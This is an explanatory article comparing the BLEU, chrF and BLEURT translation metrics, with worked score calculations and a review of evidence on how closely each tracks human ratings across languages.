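# BLEU, chrF and BLEURT: how the metrics differ and how far they track human judgement across languages

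## What the metrics compare and what human raters judge

BLEU, chrF and BLEURT are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each compares the machine's text with one a person wrote for the same purpose and returns a number meant to reflect quality. Researchers use them mostly for machine translation, and sometimes for summaries, paraphrases and other generated text.

Automatic metrics run in minutes and cost almost nothing, while human rating takes money, time and people who know both languages, so a lot of research goes without it. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 computational-linguistics conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. Readers of those papers have to rely on the automatic scores. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how closely they track human ratings, which varies a good deal between languages.

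### Candidates, references and shared words

The Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian," but a translation program might return "I don't speak Spanish!" This example comes from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which reports on that year's tests of metrics at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The program's output is the *candidate*, and the human translation it is compared with is the *reference*. A *segment* is the unit that receives one score, here a sentence but now often a short paragraph. A *system* is the model or service that produced the candidates, and its score covers its output over a whole test set.

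Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Splitting at spaces and punctuation turns the reference into five tokens: "We", "don't", "speak", "Italian" and the full stop. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens or characters, so "don't speak" is a 2-gram of tokens and "spe" is a 3-gram of characters. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A candidate that reads "We don't speak" has a token precision of three out of three but a recall of three out of five, because it lacks "Italian" and the full stop.

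The wrong translation about Spanish shares two of its five tokens with the reference ("don't" and "speak"). "None of us speaks Italian." is a good translation in most contexts, but it shares only two of its six tokens ("Italian" and the full stop), so its token precision is lower than the wrong translation's.

A better reference doesn't solve this problem, because any single reference is only one of many possible translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, describe the set of correct answers as "large and usually unknown", and their data show how much two good translations can differ. They had professional translators mark the errors in ten German versions of the same English news texts, seven produced by machines and three by people. One of the human versions was a paraphrase, in which linguists had changed the words and sentence structures of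 an existing reference as much as they could. The paraphrase received an average penalty of 1.41 points per segment, worse than the two ordinary human translations (0.75 and 0.91) but better than the best machine translation (2.02). A metric that counts words shared with one of the ordinary translations can't measure the quality of such a paraphrase.

References can also be mediocre. When raters at WMT in 2025 scored the English–Russian reference alongside the machine output, it ranked between ninth and eleventh out of 19. References are also not always written from scratch by a person. For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) announced references made by people correcting machine output, or by automatic selection and review.

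### The metrics in brief

BLEU (2002) measures the precision of token n-grams and penalizes candidates that are too short. A synonym counts as a miss, and so does the right word with a different ending.

chrF, from 2015, counts shared runs of characters instead of words, so that "speaks" still earns most of the credit for "speak". Meaning plays no part in the count, and a correct synonym with a different spelling does badly while a wrong word with a similar spelling can do well.

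BLEURT, introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained on texts that people had already rated. It takes the candidate and the reference together as input and predicts the rating a person would give. It can give credit for a paraphrase, but like BLEU and chrF it doesn't use the source text, so a mistake in the reference can distort its score.

Research on these three metrics also covers several newer or related methods. Like BLEURT, COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, and its standard version takes the source, candidate and reference as input. BERTScore matches words in the candidate and reference by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a text, with or without a reference.

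### Three ways to rate one bad translation

Human ratings are the standard against which researchers test all these metrics, but "human rating" covers several different procedures.

Under *direct assessment* (DA), a rater reads the translation and scores it from 0 to 100. The translation "I don't speak Spanish!" might get 25, the score Lavie and colleagues give it. The record doesn't include a reason for the score.

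Under *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the rater marks each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and labels it minor or major. A formula then calculates the overall score. At WMT in 2025, a minor error generally subtracted 1 point and a major error 5. A rater might mark "I" as a major error, "Spanish" as another, and the exclamation mark as a minor one, for a total of −11. A more lenient rater who considered "I" for "we" a minor error would give −7. The weights come from Freitag and colleagues, who tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and found that 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell them apart. Their original scheme subtracts only 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, which would make the strict rater's total −10.1.

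*ESA* (Error Span Annotation) combines the two. The rater marks each error and its severity, but not its category, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still on the screen. The WMT25 guidance described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect", so a score of 25 would rate the Spanish sentence as slightly worse than flawed.

Letting the rater choose the final score avoids some odd results of the MQM formula. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated using a German verb that means to put something in. The wrong verb also brought the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked two places for one mistake. A formula would have counted both errors, but the rater gave the sentence 70. MQM penalties also grow with length, so repeating a text along with its errors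 doubles the penalty, although the quality is the same.

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM rating can cost up to ten times as much per segment as a DA rating. MQM also needs specially trained raters, who may not exist for a smaller language. In their trial, the typical ESA rater spent 34 seconds on a paragraph, while the typical MQM rater spent 49. These differences help explain why WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for only two. In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which the rater sees three translations of the same text side by side.

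The choice of raters can also change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues compared their professional MQM ratings with those WMT collected in 2020 from crowd workers, researchers and translators. For Chinese–English, where the WMT raters were crowd workers who saw a reference instead of the source, the two rankings of systems were negatively correlated. For English–German, the paraphrased human translation had the lowest WMT score of the ten.

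### How far raters agree with one another

Even professionals who use the same protocol often disagree about the same translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) checked how often two experienced MQM raters agreed on which of two translations of a segment was better, or that the two were equal. They agreed about 53% of the time for Chinese–English and 57% for English–German. The places they marked as errors overlapped even less, at 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical markings.

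Human ratings vary partly because raters miss errors. When Riley and colleagues asked raters to review their own finished annotations, the raters added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. Raters also differ in strictness. Kocmi and colleagues repeated part of an earlier WMT exercise with a new group of experienced MQM raters, who marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for the original group.

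Scores from 0 to 100 show the same spread. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English–Japanese output, and two raters differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the set-up. When the same rater scored a translation again, the two scores differed by 5 to 14 points. These gaps are large compared with the differences that such ratings have to detect. With three translations on the screen, raters differed by 17 points on a typical segment, while eight of the ten systems had average scores within about 7 points of one another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a 59% overlap between the annotations of pairs of ESA raters, and steadier scores when three raters are averaged.

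Some studies find much better agreement. In *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), a study of non-literal translation, different raters' scores correlated above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for ESA in the trial by Kocmi and colleagues. The material probably accounts for some of the difference, since raters agree more easily on gross failures than on small flaws. Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second rater's scores identified the translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, where systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, the second rater reached 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 76% for a program that looked only at the source text. For Russian, where gross failures were rare, both reached 13%.

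Percentage agreement can also make human raters look more consistent than they are. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), two people agreed on whether a translation was satisfactory 69% of the time for Bengali, 70% for Indonesian and 77% for Korean. But most verdicts were "yes", so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

Because human raters disagree with one another, a metric that predicted their average opinion perfectly would still often contradict any one of them. In the conversation study, an LLM judge agreed with people 75% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 between metrics and people on chemistry texts, a kind of text the metrics had not been trained on, but human raters reached 0.96 with one another.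 They therefore recommend comparing every metric's agreement with people to the agreement among the people.

### Which system, or which translation

People use metrics to compare either *systems* over a whole test set or translations of a single *segment*. The first comparison helps a developer choose between two models, and the second helps someone decide which of two translations of a paragraph to publish.

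Comparing systems is easier than scoring single segments, because random disagreement about segments tends to cancel out over hundreds of them. Kocmi and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation, around 0.23 to 0.25, between their ESA scores for single segments and WMT's own MQM scores. But when they averaged the scores for each system, ESA put 95% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as MQM did. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable MQM ranking still needs about 950 rated segments per system for English–German, and about 3,700 for Chinese–English, where the raters differed more in strictness.

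A metric can be useful for choosing between translation systems but a poor guide to the quality of a single translation. A claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the correlation was measured across systems or across individual translations.

### Why most of the evidence comes from translation

WMT is the main reason machine translation has a public archive of human ratings that few other kinds of text generation can match. Its organisers set shared tasks every year; WMT (2025) ran ten of them. Teams translate a common test set, people rate the translations, and metric developers score the same translations separately. In 2026 the developers had to submit their scores by 2 August, about a month before the human ratings were due, so nobody could adjust a metric to fit the ratings. The organisers then make the ratings public.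 The 2026 task page links to rankings from 2008 to 2015, DA scores from 2016 to 2022, MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024 and ESA annotations from 2025. Developers use this archive both to train learned metrics and to test them.

Translation is also fairly easy to rate, because the source fixes what the output should mean. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared rater agreement across several tasks on an index with a maximum of 1. Agreement was roughly 0.88 or higher for translation and headlines, but only 0.70 to 0.77 for paraphrases and 0.68 for the clarity of summaries. Results for BLEU or BLEURT on translation may therefore not carry over to summaries.

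The WMT organisers ran BLEU and chrF among their baselines in 2025 and listed both for 2026. BLEURT was on neither list, so the newest WMT results provide mostly indirect evidence about it, through related metrics such as COMET.

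## Calculating BLEU and chrF

BLEU and chrF both score a candidate by counting the n-grams it shares with the reference, so a reader can check either score by hand. Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on friday". Candidate A replaces "proposal" with "plan", a harmless synonym in most contexts. Candidate B replaces "rejected" with "accepted", which reverses the meaning. Both candidates get the same BLEU score, and B gets the higher chrF score.

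### BLEU, step by step

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It starts from n-gram precision, which repetition can inflate. If the reference contains "the" twice, a candidate consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7. BLEU prevents this by *clipping* the counts, so that an n-gram is counted no more often than it occurs in the reference, and the candidate gets 2/7. If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

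BLEU needs this clipped precision for n-grams of one, two, three and four tokens. Matches of single words mainly reflect whether the candidate has the right content, while longer matches also reflect whether the words come in a natural order. These are the matches for the two candidates:

| Length | Matches in A ("plan") | Matches in B ("accepted") | Precision of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, committee, rejected, the, on, friday | the, committee, the, proposal, on, friday | 6/7 |
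| 2 | the committee, committee rejected, rejected the, on friday | the committee, the proposal, proposal on, on friday | 4/6 |
| 3 | the committee rejected, committee rejected the | the proposal on, proposal on friday | 2/5 |
| 4 | the committee rejected the | the proposal on friday | 1/4 |

A and B match different n-grams but the same number of each length, because in both sentences the changed word is third from one end.

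BLEU then combines the four precisions into their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Here the product is 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.0571, and its fourth root is 0.489. Precision usually falls steeply as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average, here 0.543, would mostly reflect the single words. The geometric mean gives the long n-grams more influence, and it drops to zero if any of the four precisions is zero.

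Precision alone would also give high scores to candidates that are too short. "The committee rejected the proposal" leaves out the date, yet every n-gram in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty*. If the candidate has c tokens and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For the candidate without the date, c is 5 and r is 7, so the penalty is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and BLEU is 67.0 out of 100.

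Writing p₁ to p₄ for the four precisions, the whole formula is:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Candidates A and B both have seven tokens, like the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and both score 48.9. BLEU has no separate penalty for a candidate that is too long, but surplus words lower its precision.

### Whole test sets and single sentences

The IBM team designed BLEU for whole test sets. To score one, a program adds up the matches and the totals for each n-gram length over all segments, then calculates the precisions and the brevity penalty. The result is therefore not the average of the sentence scores.

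Averaging sentence scores can give a very different result from adding up the counts. Suppose a test set consists of candidate A and the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish!", whose reference is "We don't speak Italian." Two of the wrong translation's five tokens and one of its four 2-grams match the reference, but none of its 3-grams or 4-grams do, so it scores zero on its own. The average of the two sentence scores is 24.4. Adding up the counts across both segments gives precisions of 8/12, 5/10, 2/8 and 1/6, and a BLEU of 34.3.

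The documentation of SacreBLEU, an open-source program for calculating BLEU and chrF, includes a real example of the same calculation, for an English–German system from WMT's 2017 test. The system's precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%. Its output is longer than the reference (62,880 tokens against 61,287), so there is no brevity penalty, and the fourth root of the product of the precisions gives the reported BLEU of 20.8. The score also depends on how the program splits text into tokens. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings.

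A set of thousands of sentences almost always contains at least one matching 4-gram. A single sentence often has none, and then its BLEU is zero however many words it has right. Programs that score single sentences avoid this by *smoothing*, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. In one common method, the first zero becomes half a match, the next a quarter, and so on. The wrong translation about Spanish then gets 0.5/3 for its 3-grams and 0.25/2 for its 4-grams, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 21.4. The same method gives the good translation "None of us speaks Italian." only 16.2. Smoothing makes the two sentences comparable, but the wrong one still scores higher.

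*A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) measured how much smoothing helps, using WMT data from 2012 and 2013 for translation between English and five European languages. The comparison used pairs of translations in which a person had judged one to be better. For translation into English, the reported correlations imply that BLEU without smoothing agreed with the person on about 58% of the pairs, counting ties as half. The halving method raised this to 61%, and the best of the seven methods tested raised it to 62%. For translation out of English, agreement rose from 56% to 59%. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the choice of smoothing method matters much less than BLEU's weakness on single sentences.

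### chrF, step by step

The standard version of chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, first removes all spaces. The reference becomes "thecommitteerejectedtheproposalonfriday", which has 39 characters. Candidate A has 35 characters and candidate B has 39. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) points out that removing the spaces joins the words. An n-gram can therefore run across a word boundary, like "lonf" from "proposal on friday".

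For each length from one to six characters, chrF needs both precision and recall, and it clips the matches as BLEU does.

| Length | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34/35 | 34/39 | 36/39 |
| 2 | 30/34 | 30/38 | 32/38 |
| 3 | 28/33 | 28/37 | 30/37 |
| 4 | 26/32 | 26/36 | 28/36 |
| 5 | 24/31 | 24/35 | 26/35 |
| 6 | 22/30 | 22/34 | 24/34 |
| Average | 0.8370 | 0.7455 | 0.8004 |

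The runs of characters that each candidate shares with the reference give a quick check on the counts. Candidate A's first 24 characters, up to the "p" of "plan", match the reference, as do its last eight, "onfriday". A run of 24 characters contains 21 4-grams and a run of eight contains five, which makes 26. Candidate B shares the first 12 characters and the last 22, which gives 9 + 19 = 28. The same method works for every n-gram length from two to six. It doesn't quite work for single characters, because letters outside these runs can match too. The "l" and the "a" of "plan" count as matches, but the "n" doesn't, since the reference has only one "n" and it is already matched by the "n" in "on".

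chrF then averages the six precisions into P and the six recalls into R, and combines them into an F-score:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

*CHRF deconstructed* (Popović, 2016) describes β as the factor by which recall outweighs precision, and its usual value is 2. The F-score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, and with β = 2 recall gets four fifths of the weight and precision one fifth. Candidate A scores 5 × 0.8370 × 0.7455 / (4 × 0.8370 + 0.7455) = 0.762, or 76.2. Candidate B's precision and recall are both 80.0, so its F-score is also 80.0.

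B scores higher despite having the opposite meaning, partly because "accepted" shares its last three letters with "rejected", so B matches part of the word it gets wrong. A has higher precision because "plan" is short and adds few wrong n-grams, but it has lower recall because it lacks the longer word "proposal". With precision and recall weighted equally, A would score 78.9, still below B. A would score higher than B only if precision counted for more than recall. With β = 1/2, A would score 81.7, while B would stay at 80.0.

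Lavie and colleagues ran chrF at WMT in 2025 with the settings used here: up to six characters, no spaces and β = 2. Ma and colleagues had used β = 3 in 2019, so chrF scores from the two years are not on the same scale. They also calculated chrF with two programs on the same settings and got slightly different scores. One program scored a system by averaging its segment scores.

### chrF++ adds words

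A metric based only on characters can score a bad translation too highly if it happens to contain many of the right letters. To correct this, Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, compared scores with direct assessment ratings for 12 sets of translations, ten into English and two into Russian. Scores based on word n-grams were too low for many translations that people rated highly, so she tried combinations of character and word n-grams.

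Short word n-grams correlated better with the ratings than longer ones. The average correlation was 0.537 for single words and 0.531 for 2-grams, but only 0.414 for 4-grams. chrF++ adds word 1-grams and 2-grams to the six character lengths and averages all eight. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.585, slightly higher than plain chrF's 0.574. For Russian, a version that added only single words did slightly better than chrF++. Popović suggested Russian's many word forms and fairly free word order as possible reasons, but considered the test set too small to be conclusive. For Chinese, she submitted plain chrF to that year's WMT test because it is often unclear what counts as a word in Chinese.

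In the committee example, A scores 76.2 on chrF++ and B scores 79.1. The two candidates have the same word counts, so adding words narrows the gap from nearly four points to nearly three but can't reverse it. The extra n-grams also shift the scale. The English–German system with a BLEU of 20.8 scores 52.0 on chrF and 49.0 on chrF++, so a table labelled only "chrF" may be ambiguous by a few points.

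### How different changes affect the scores

Other changes to the same reference make the effects of the two formulas easier to see.

| Change to the reference | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| "plan" for "proposal" | 48.9 | 76.2 |
| "accepted" for "rejected" | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| "rejects" for "rejected" | 48.9 | 87.9 |
| "monday" for "friday" | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| "on friday" moved to the front | 70.7 | 92.9 |
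| "on friday" left out | 67.0 | 81.6 |
| "after lunch" added at the end | 72.6 | 94.8 |

The top three rows show how matching exact words differs from matching parts of words. BLEU scores "rejects" no higher than "accepted", while "rejects" loses only about 12 points on chrF. This gives chrF an advantage when a translation differs from the reference in little more than a word ending.

In a 2016 study, Popović found signs of this advantage in human ratings. She compared chrF with an F-score on word n-grams, a simpler relative of BLEU, on three sets of translations that people had rated directly. Both metrics gave mostly low scores to badly rated sentences. Among the top-rated sentences, the word F-scores varied much more than the chrF scores, because many good translations scored far too low. In the English–Serbian set, the standard deviation for these sentences was 25.0 for the word F-score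 but only 7.7 for chrF. The English–Spanish figures were closer, at 21.7 and 17.3. The Serbian set had only about 200 segments, and Popović called the experiment preliminary.

In the English–Spanish data, the word score could pick out one system that was much worse than the rest, but was less good at separating the other three, which were closer together. When Popović compared all four, the two metrics agreed with the human ratings about equally well. After she removed the bad system, the correlation with those ratings was 0.313 for characters and 0.275 for words.

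The position of a changed word also affects the score, especially for BLEU. The last word of a sentence belongs to only one 4-gram, while a word in the middle can belong to four. Replacing "friday" with "monday" is a factual error, but BLEU stays at 80.9 because the word comes at the end. The harmless synonym "plan" breaks three of the four 4-grams and lowers BLEU to 48.9.

Moving "on friday" to the front doesn't change the meaning, but it breaks up some of the long word n-grams and lowers BLEU by 29 points. chrF falls by only seven points because its longest n-grams have six characters, often less than a word, so reordering mainly affects the n-grams where the moved pieces join. This is an advantage when the reordering is legitimate, as it is here, but it also means that chrF penalizes scrambled word order only lightly.

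The last two rows show the effect of favouring recall. The candidate without "on friday" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.780, while the candidate with "after lunch" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.785. With β = 1 they would score almost the same, 87.7 and 87.9, but with β = 2 they score 81.6 and 94.8. The two missing words therefore lower the score by 18 points, compared with five for the two invented words. BLEU has no recall term and relies on the brevity penalty to catch missing words, so its scores for the two candidates are much closer together. The penalty is also a crude substitute for recall because it depends only on length, and over a whole test set a sentence that is too long can offset one that is too short.

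Favouring recall can cause problems when developers use chrF to train a system as well as to evaluate it. Popović mentions a team that chose β = 1 for training because β = 3 had led its system to produce overly long sentences.

### Why a BLEU of 40 is not a chrF of 40

Both metrics run from 0 to 100, but neither gives the percentage of a translation that is correct. Candidate A, for example, has six of its seven words right but scores 48.9 on BLEU.

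The two metrics also score unrelated sentences differently. "My sister bought a new bicycle yesterday" is unrelated to the reference, and its BLEU is zero. Its chrF is about 13, because 24 of its 34 letters match letters in the reference, as do a few pairs such as "er" and "da". Any two English sentences of similar length will share letters in this way.

The same system can get very different BLEU and chrF scores. SacreBLEU's documentation lists four online systems on the same English–German test, with BLEU scores of 15.5, 18.2, 20.8 and 26.7 and chrF scores, in the same order, of 49.3, 51.6, 52.0 and 56.3. On that test, a score of 40 would be far above all four systems in BLEU but far below them in chrF.

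BLEU and chrF scores can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate. The two weakest systems differ by 2.7 BLEU points and 2.3 chrF points, while the middle two differ by 2.6 BLEU points but only 0.4 chrF points. The metrics measure different things, so the relation between their scores depends on how the systems differ.

### The experiments that launched the metrics

The IBM team's main evidence for BLEU came from one language pair, Chinese–English. They used BLEU with two reference translations to score five sets of translations of 500 sentences from news stories. Three sets came from commercial translation systems and two from human translators. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese living in the United States rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese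 speakers.

These correlations helped make BLEU the standard metric, but each rests on only five points. The human translators scored far above the machines, with BLEU scores of about 19 and 26, while the best machine scored about 9. A high correlation is easy to get when the points fall into two groups so far apart. The experiment showed that BLEU could distinguish human translators from the machines of 2002, but it gave little information about how well BLEU compares systems of similar quality. Even with two references to match, a competent human translation scored only about 26.

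chrF had a broader start. In 2015 Popović used the human rankings from three years of WMT, 2012 to 2014, in which raters had said which of several translations was better. She tried β = 1 and β = 3. For translation out of English, the version with β = 3 agreed with the rankings of single segments better than any metric in the 2014 WMT test had done.

The usual value of β, 2, comes from tests a year later, in which Popović compared 11 values from 1/6 to 6 on 20 sets of translations from WMT 2014 and 2015. Half were into English and the rest into French, German, Czech, Russian, Hindi and Finnish. The average rank correlation was highest at β = 2, but the differences were small: 0.370, against 0.365 for β = 1 and 0.367 for β = 6. The choice mattered a little more for translation out of English, with 0.353 for β = 2 and 0.342 for β = 1, which fits the idea that recall is more important in languages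 with many word forms.

She also tested whether to give some character n-gram lengths more weight. Single characters had the lowest correlation, at 0.280, and 3-grams the highest, at 0.367. But none of the weightings she tried was clearly better than equal weights for all six lengths, so she kept the simple average for chrF.

Switching from words to characters mattered much more than any of this tuning. The best F-score on word n-grams reached only 0.309, below every version of chrF in the study, even those with badly chosen values of β. But the study covered only seven target languages, six of them European, which is limited evidence for a metric that researchers now use across many scripts. Popović listed Arabic and Chinese among the languages still to be tested.

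## How BLEURT produces a score

A reader can recalculate a BLEU or chrF score by hand, but not a BLEURT score, which a neural network computes using hundreds of millions of weights set during training. The reader can still find out which texts and ratings the network learned from, and these largely determine where its scores are reliable.

### From two sentences to one number

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT at Google on top of BERT, an existing language model for English. BERT computes a vector, called an embedding, for each token based on its context. In the larger of BLEURT's two original versions, each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

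To score a pair, the software joins the reference and the candidate into one sequence and puts a special token at the front. BERT's 24 layers then pass information back and forth between all the positions. If the reference has "proposal" where the candidate has "plan", the vector for "plan" can reflect both words. The special token has no meaning of its own, and its vector serves as a summary of the whole pair. A final layer turns that vector, v, into the score:

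score = W · v + b

W is a list of weights, one for each number in v, and b is a constant, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in v, plus b. The calculation doesn't explicitly count matching words. It depends entirely on what the network has learned whether a translation gets credit for using "plan" instead of "proposal", or loses credit for using "accepted" instead of "rejected".

### Three rounds of training

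BERT comes already trained to fill in words hidden from a large amount of ordinary text. It learned a lot about English this way, but nothing about ratings.

Few human ratings were available for training the model directly. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, put the largest public collection at about 260,000 ratings, all for news texts. Translation systems also improve, so a metric trained on output from 2015 soon has to score translations better than any in its training data.

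Sellam and colleagues therefore added a round of training on artificial data. They automatically altered 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia to make about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. For some pairs, they hid up to 15 words and had BERT fill the gaps, which changed the wording but kept the sentence fluent. For others, they translated the sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase and sometimes a realistic translation error. They also deleted words at random from about 30% of the altered sentences, sometimes removing nearly every word, to prepare the metric for truncated or empty output.

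No person rated these pairs. The network instead learned to predict nine signals that other programs can calculate cheaply:

| Signal | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| BLEU | The BLEU score of the altered sentence |
| ROUGE | Precision, recall and F-score of ROUGE, an overlap metric common in work on summaries |
| BERTScore | Precision, recall and F-score of matches between word embeddings |
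| Back-translation likelihood (four signals) | How probable one sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French or German |
| Entailment | The probabilities that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the alteration came from back-translation or from filled gaps |

The committee example shows why several signals are useful. "The committee rejected the plan on friday" and "the committee accepted the proposal on friday" have the same BLEU score against the reference, so predicting BLEU can't teach the network to tell them apart. A good entailment classifier would label the "accepted" sentence a contradiction of the reference, and the network must detect the reversal to predict that label.

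Calculating the back-translation likelihood exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of reaching the altered sentence through every possible French sentence, which is impossible. Sellam and colleagues instead used only the most probable French translation of the original. They took the log-probability of translating that French sentence into the altered sentence, then divided it by the number of tokens in the altered sentence so that long sentences would not score lower just for being long.

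The last round uses human ratings from WMT. For each pair the network predicts a score, and training adjusts all its weights, including those inside BERT, to reduce the average squared error:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (human rating − predicted score)²

Squaring the errors penalises one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. It also pushes predictions towards averages, because when raters give similar translations different ratings, the mean of those ratings is the prediction with the smallest squared error. A BLEURT score therefore estimates the average rating but doesn't indicate how much raters would disagree.

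### How much the artificial data helps

Sellam and colleagues trained each version of BLEURT with and without the Wikipedia round, then tested it on translations into English from three years of WMT. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. These are the averages over seven language pairs a year, multiplied by 100:

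| WMT test | Ratings for training | Smaller BLEURT, without → with | Larger BLEURT, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 56.8 → 61.0 | 59.8 → 62.5 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 33.6 → 34.9 | 34.5 → 35.6 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 32.3 → 33.6 | 33.2 → 33.8 |

Ties aside, a rise from 59.8 to 62.5 means the metric orders about 81% of pairs correctly instead of 80%. The gain is modest, but it appears in every year, and it raised the smaller network's score above that of a larger one trained without the Wikipedia round. The largest single improvement was 7.4 points, for the smaller network on Chinese–English in 2017.

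The team attributed the bigger gains in 2017 to the small number of ratings available for training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller network gained 1.3 points in both 2018 and 2019, even though it had 15 times as many training ratings in 2019. The test ratings from those two years were also noisier, which lowers every metric's agreement with human judgement and probably shrinks the differences between metrics.

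The team tested the nine signals by training on one at a time, and then on all except one. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation likelihoods improved agreement with human judgement, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. The team still kept both because it thought they might be useful for other kinds of text, so the original BLEURT was trained partly to predict BLEU scores, even though it was meant to improve on BLEU.

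The artificial data matters much more when the test translations are better than the training translations. To create this mismatch, the team sorted the 2017 data into ten bins, numbered from 1 for the worst-rated translations to 10 for the best. They kept a translation from bin B for training with probability 1/B^α, and for testing with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. With α = 1, a translation in the best bin had one chance in ten of entering the training set. With α = 3, it had one chance in a thousand, so the network was trained almost entirely on bad translations and then tested on good ones.

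Without the Wikipedia round, BLEURT did worse than BERTScore once the training data had a skew of α = 1, and worse than sentence-level BLEU from α = 1.5. With it, BLEURT fell below them only at α = 3. Some of this drop may come from a lack of data, because the filter that skews the training data also shrinks it. At α = 3, only 11.9% of the 5,344 training records were left, or about 640. All the metrics' scores also matched human judgements less closely as the test translations got better, since good translations are harder to rank.

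The results were similar on a different task. In the WebNLG challenge, systems turn database entries about buildings, cities or artists into sentences. People had rated 4,677 pairs of outputs and references for meaning, grammar and fluency. A plain BERT model needed about a third of these ratings to beat the older metrics on most of the tests. After the Wikipedia round of training, BLEURT was competitive with 836 ratings. When it had also been trained on the WMT ratings, it roughly matched BERTScore without using any WebNLG ratings.

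### BLEURT-20 and its languages

The original BLEURT works only for English output. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) describes a first multilingual extension. In October 2021 Google released BLEURT-20, which is still the version it recommends. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the research behind BLEURT-20.

BLEURT-20 replaces BERT with RemBERT, a model with 32 layers and 579 million weights that was trained on text in 104 languages. The final layer works as before, but the training is different. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the project's page on its released models, BLEURT-20 was trained on about 430,000 WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 artificial pairs. Each artificial pair combines a reference with either a copy of it, labelled perfect, or a string of random tokens, labelled catastrophic.

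These pairs came from WMT data, although Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, give Wikipedia as their source. The source affects how far the earlier experiments apply to BLEURT-20, because they tested English models trained on millions of altered Wikipedia sentences. BLEURT-20 has a larger base model and was trained on many more ratings and much cruder artificial data, so it could be more or less robust to better translations than those models.

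BLEURT-20 has been checked against human judgement in far fewer languages than the 104 that RemBERT covers. The WMT ratings from those years, used to train it, cover 12 target languages: English, which has by far the most ratings, German, Chinese, Czech, Russian, Finnish, Estonian, Kazakh, Lithuanian, Gujarati, French and Turkish. Google Research lists 13 languages in which it tested the finished metric, and seven of them had no ratings in the training data: Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish, Tamil and Vietnamese. For the remaining languages, roughly 85, the network was trained only on ordinary text, without ratings, and its developers list no tests.

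BLEURT-20 can produce sensible scores in a language that had no human ratings in its training data, because RemBERT represents many languages in a shared vector space. What the final layer learns about omissions in German can therefore carry over to Polish. Pu and colleagues tested this by training on English ratings, then adding ratings in other languages step by step, but never in Japanese, Polish or Tamil. As they added languages, agreement with human judgement rose in those three.

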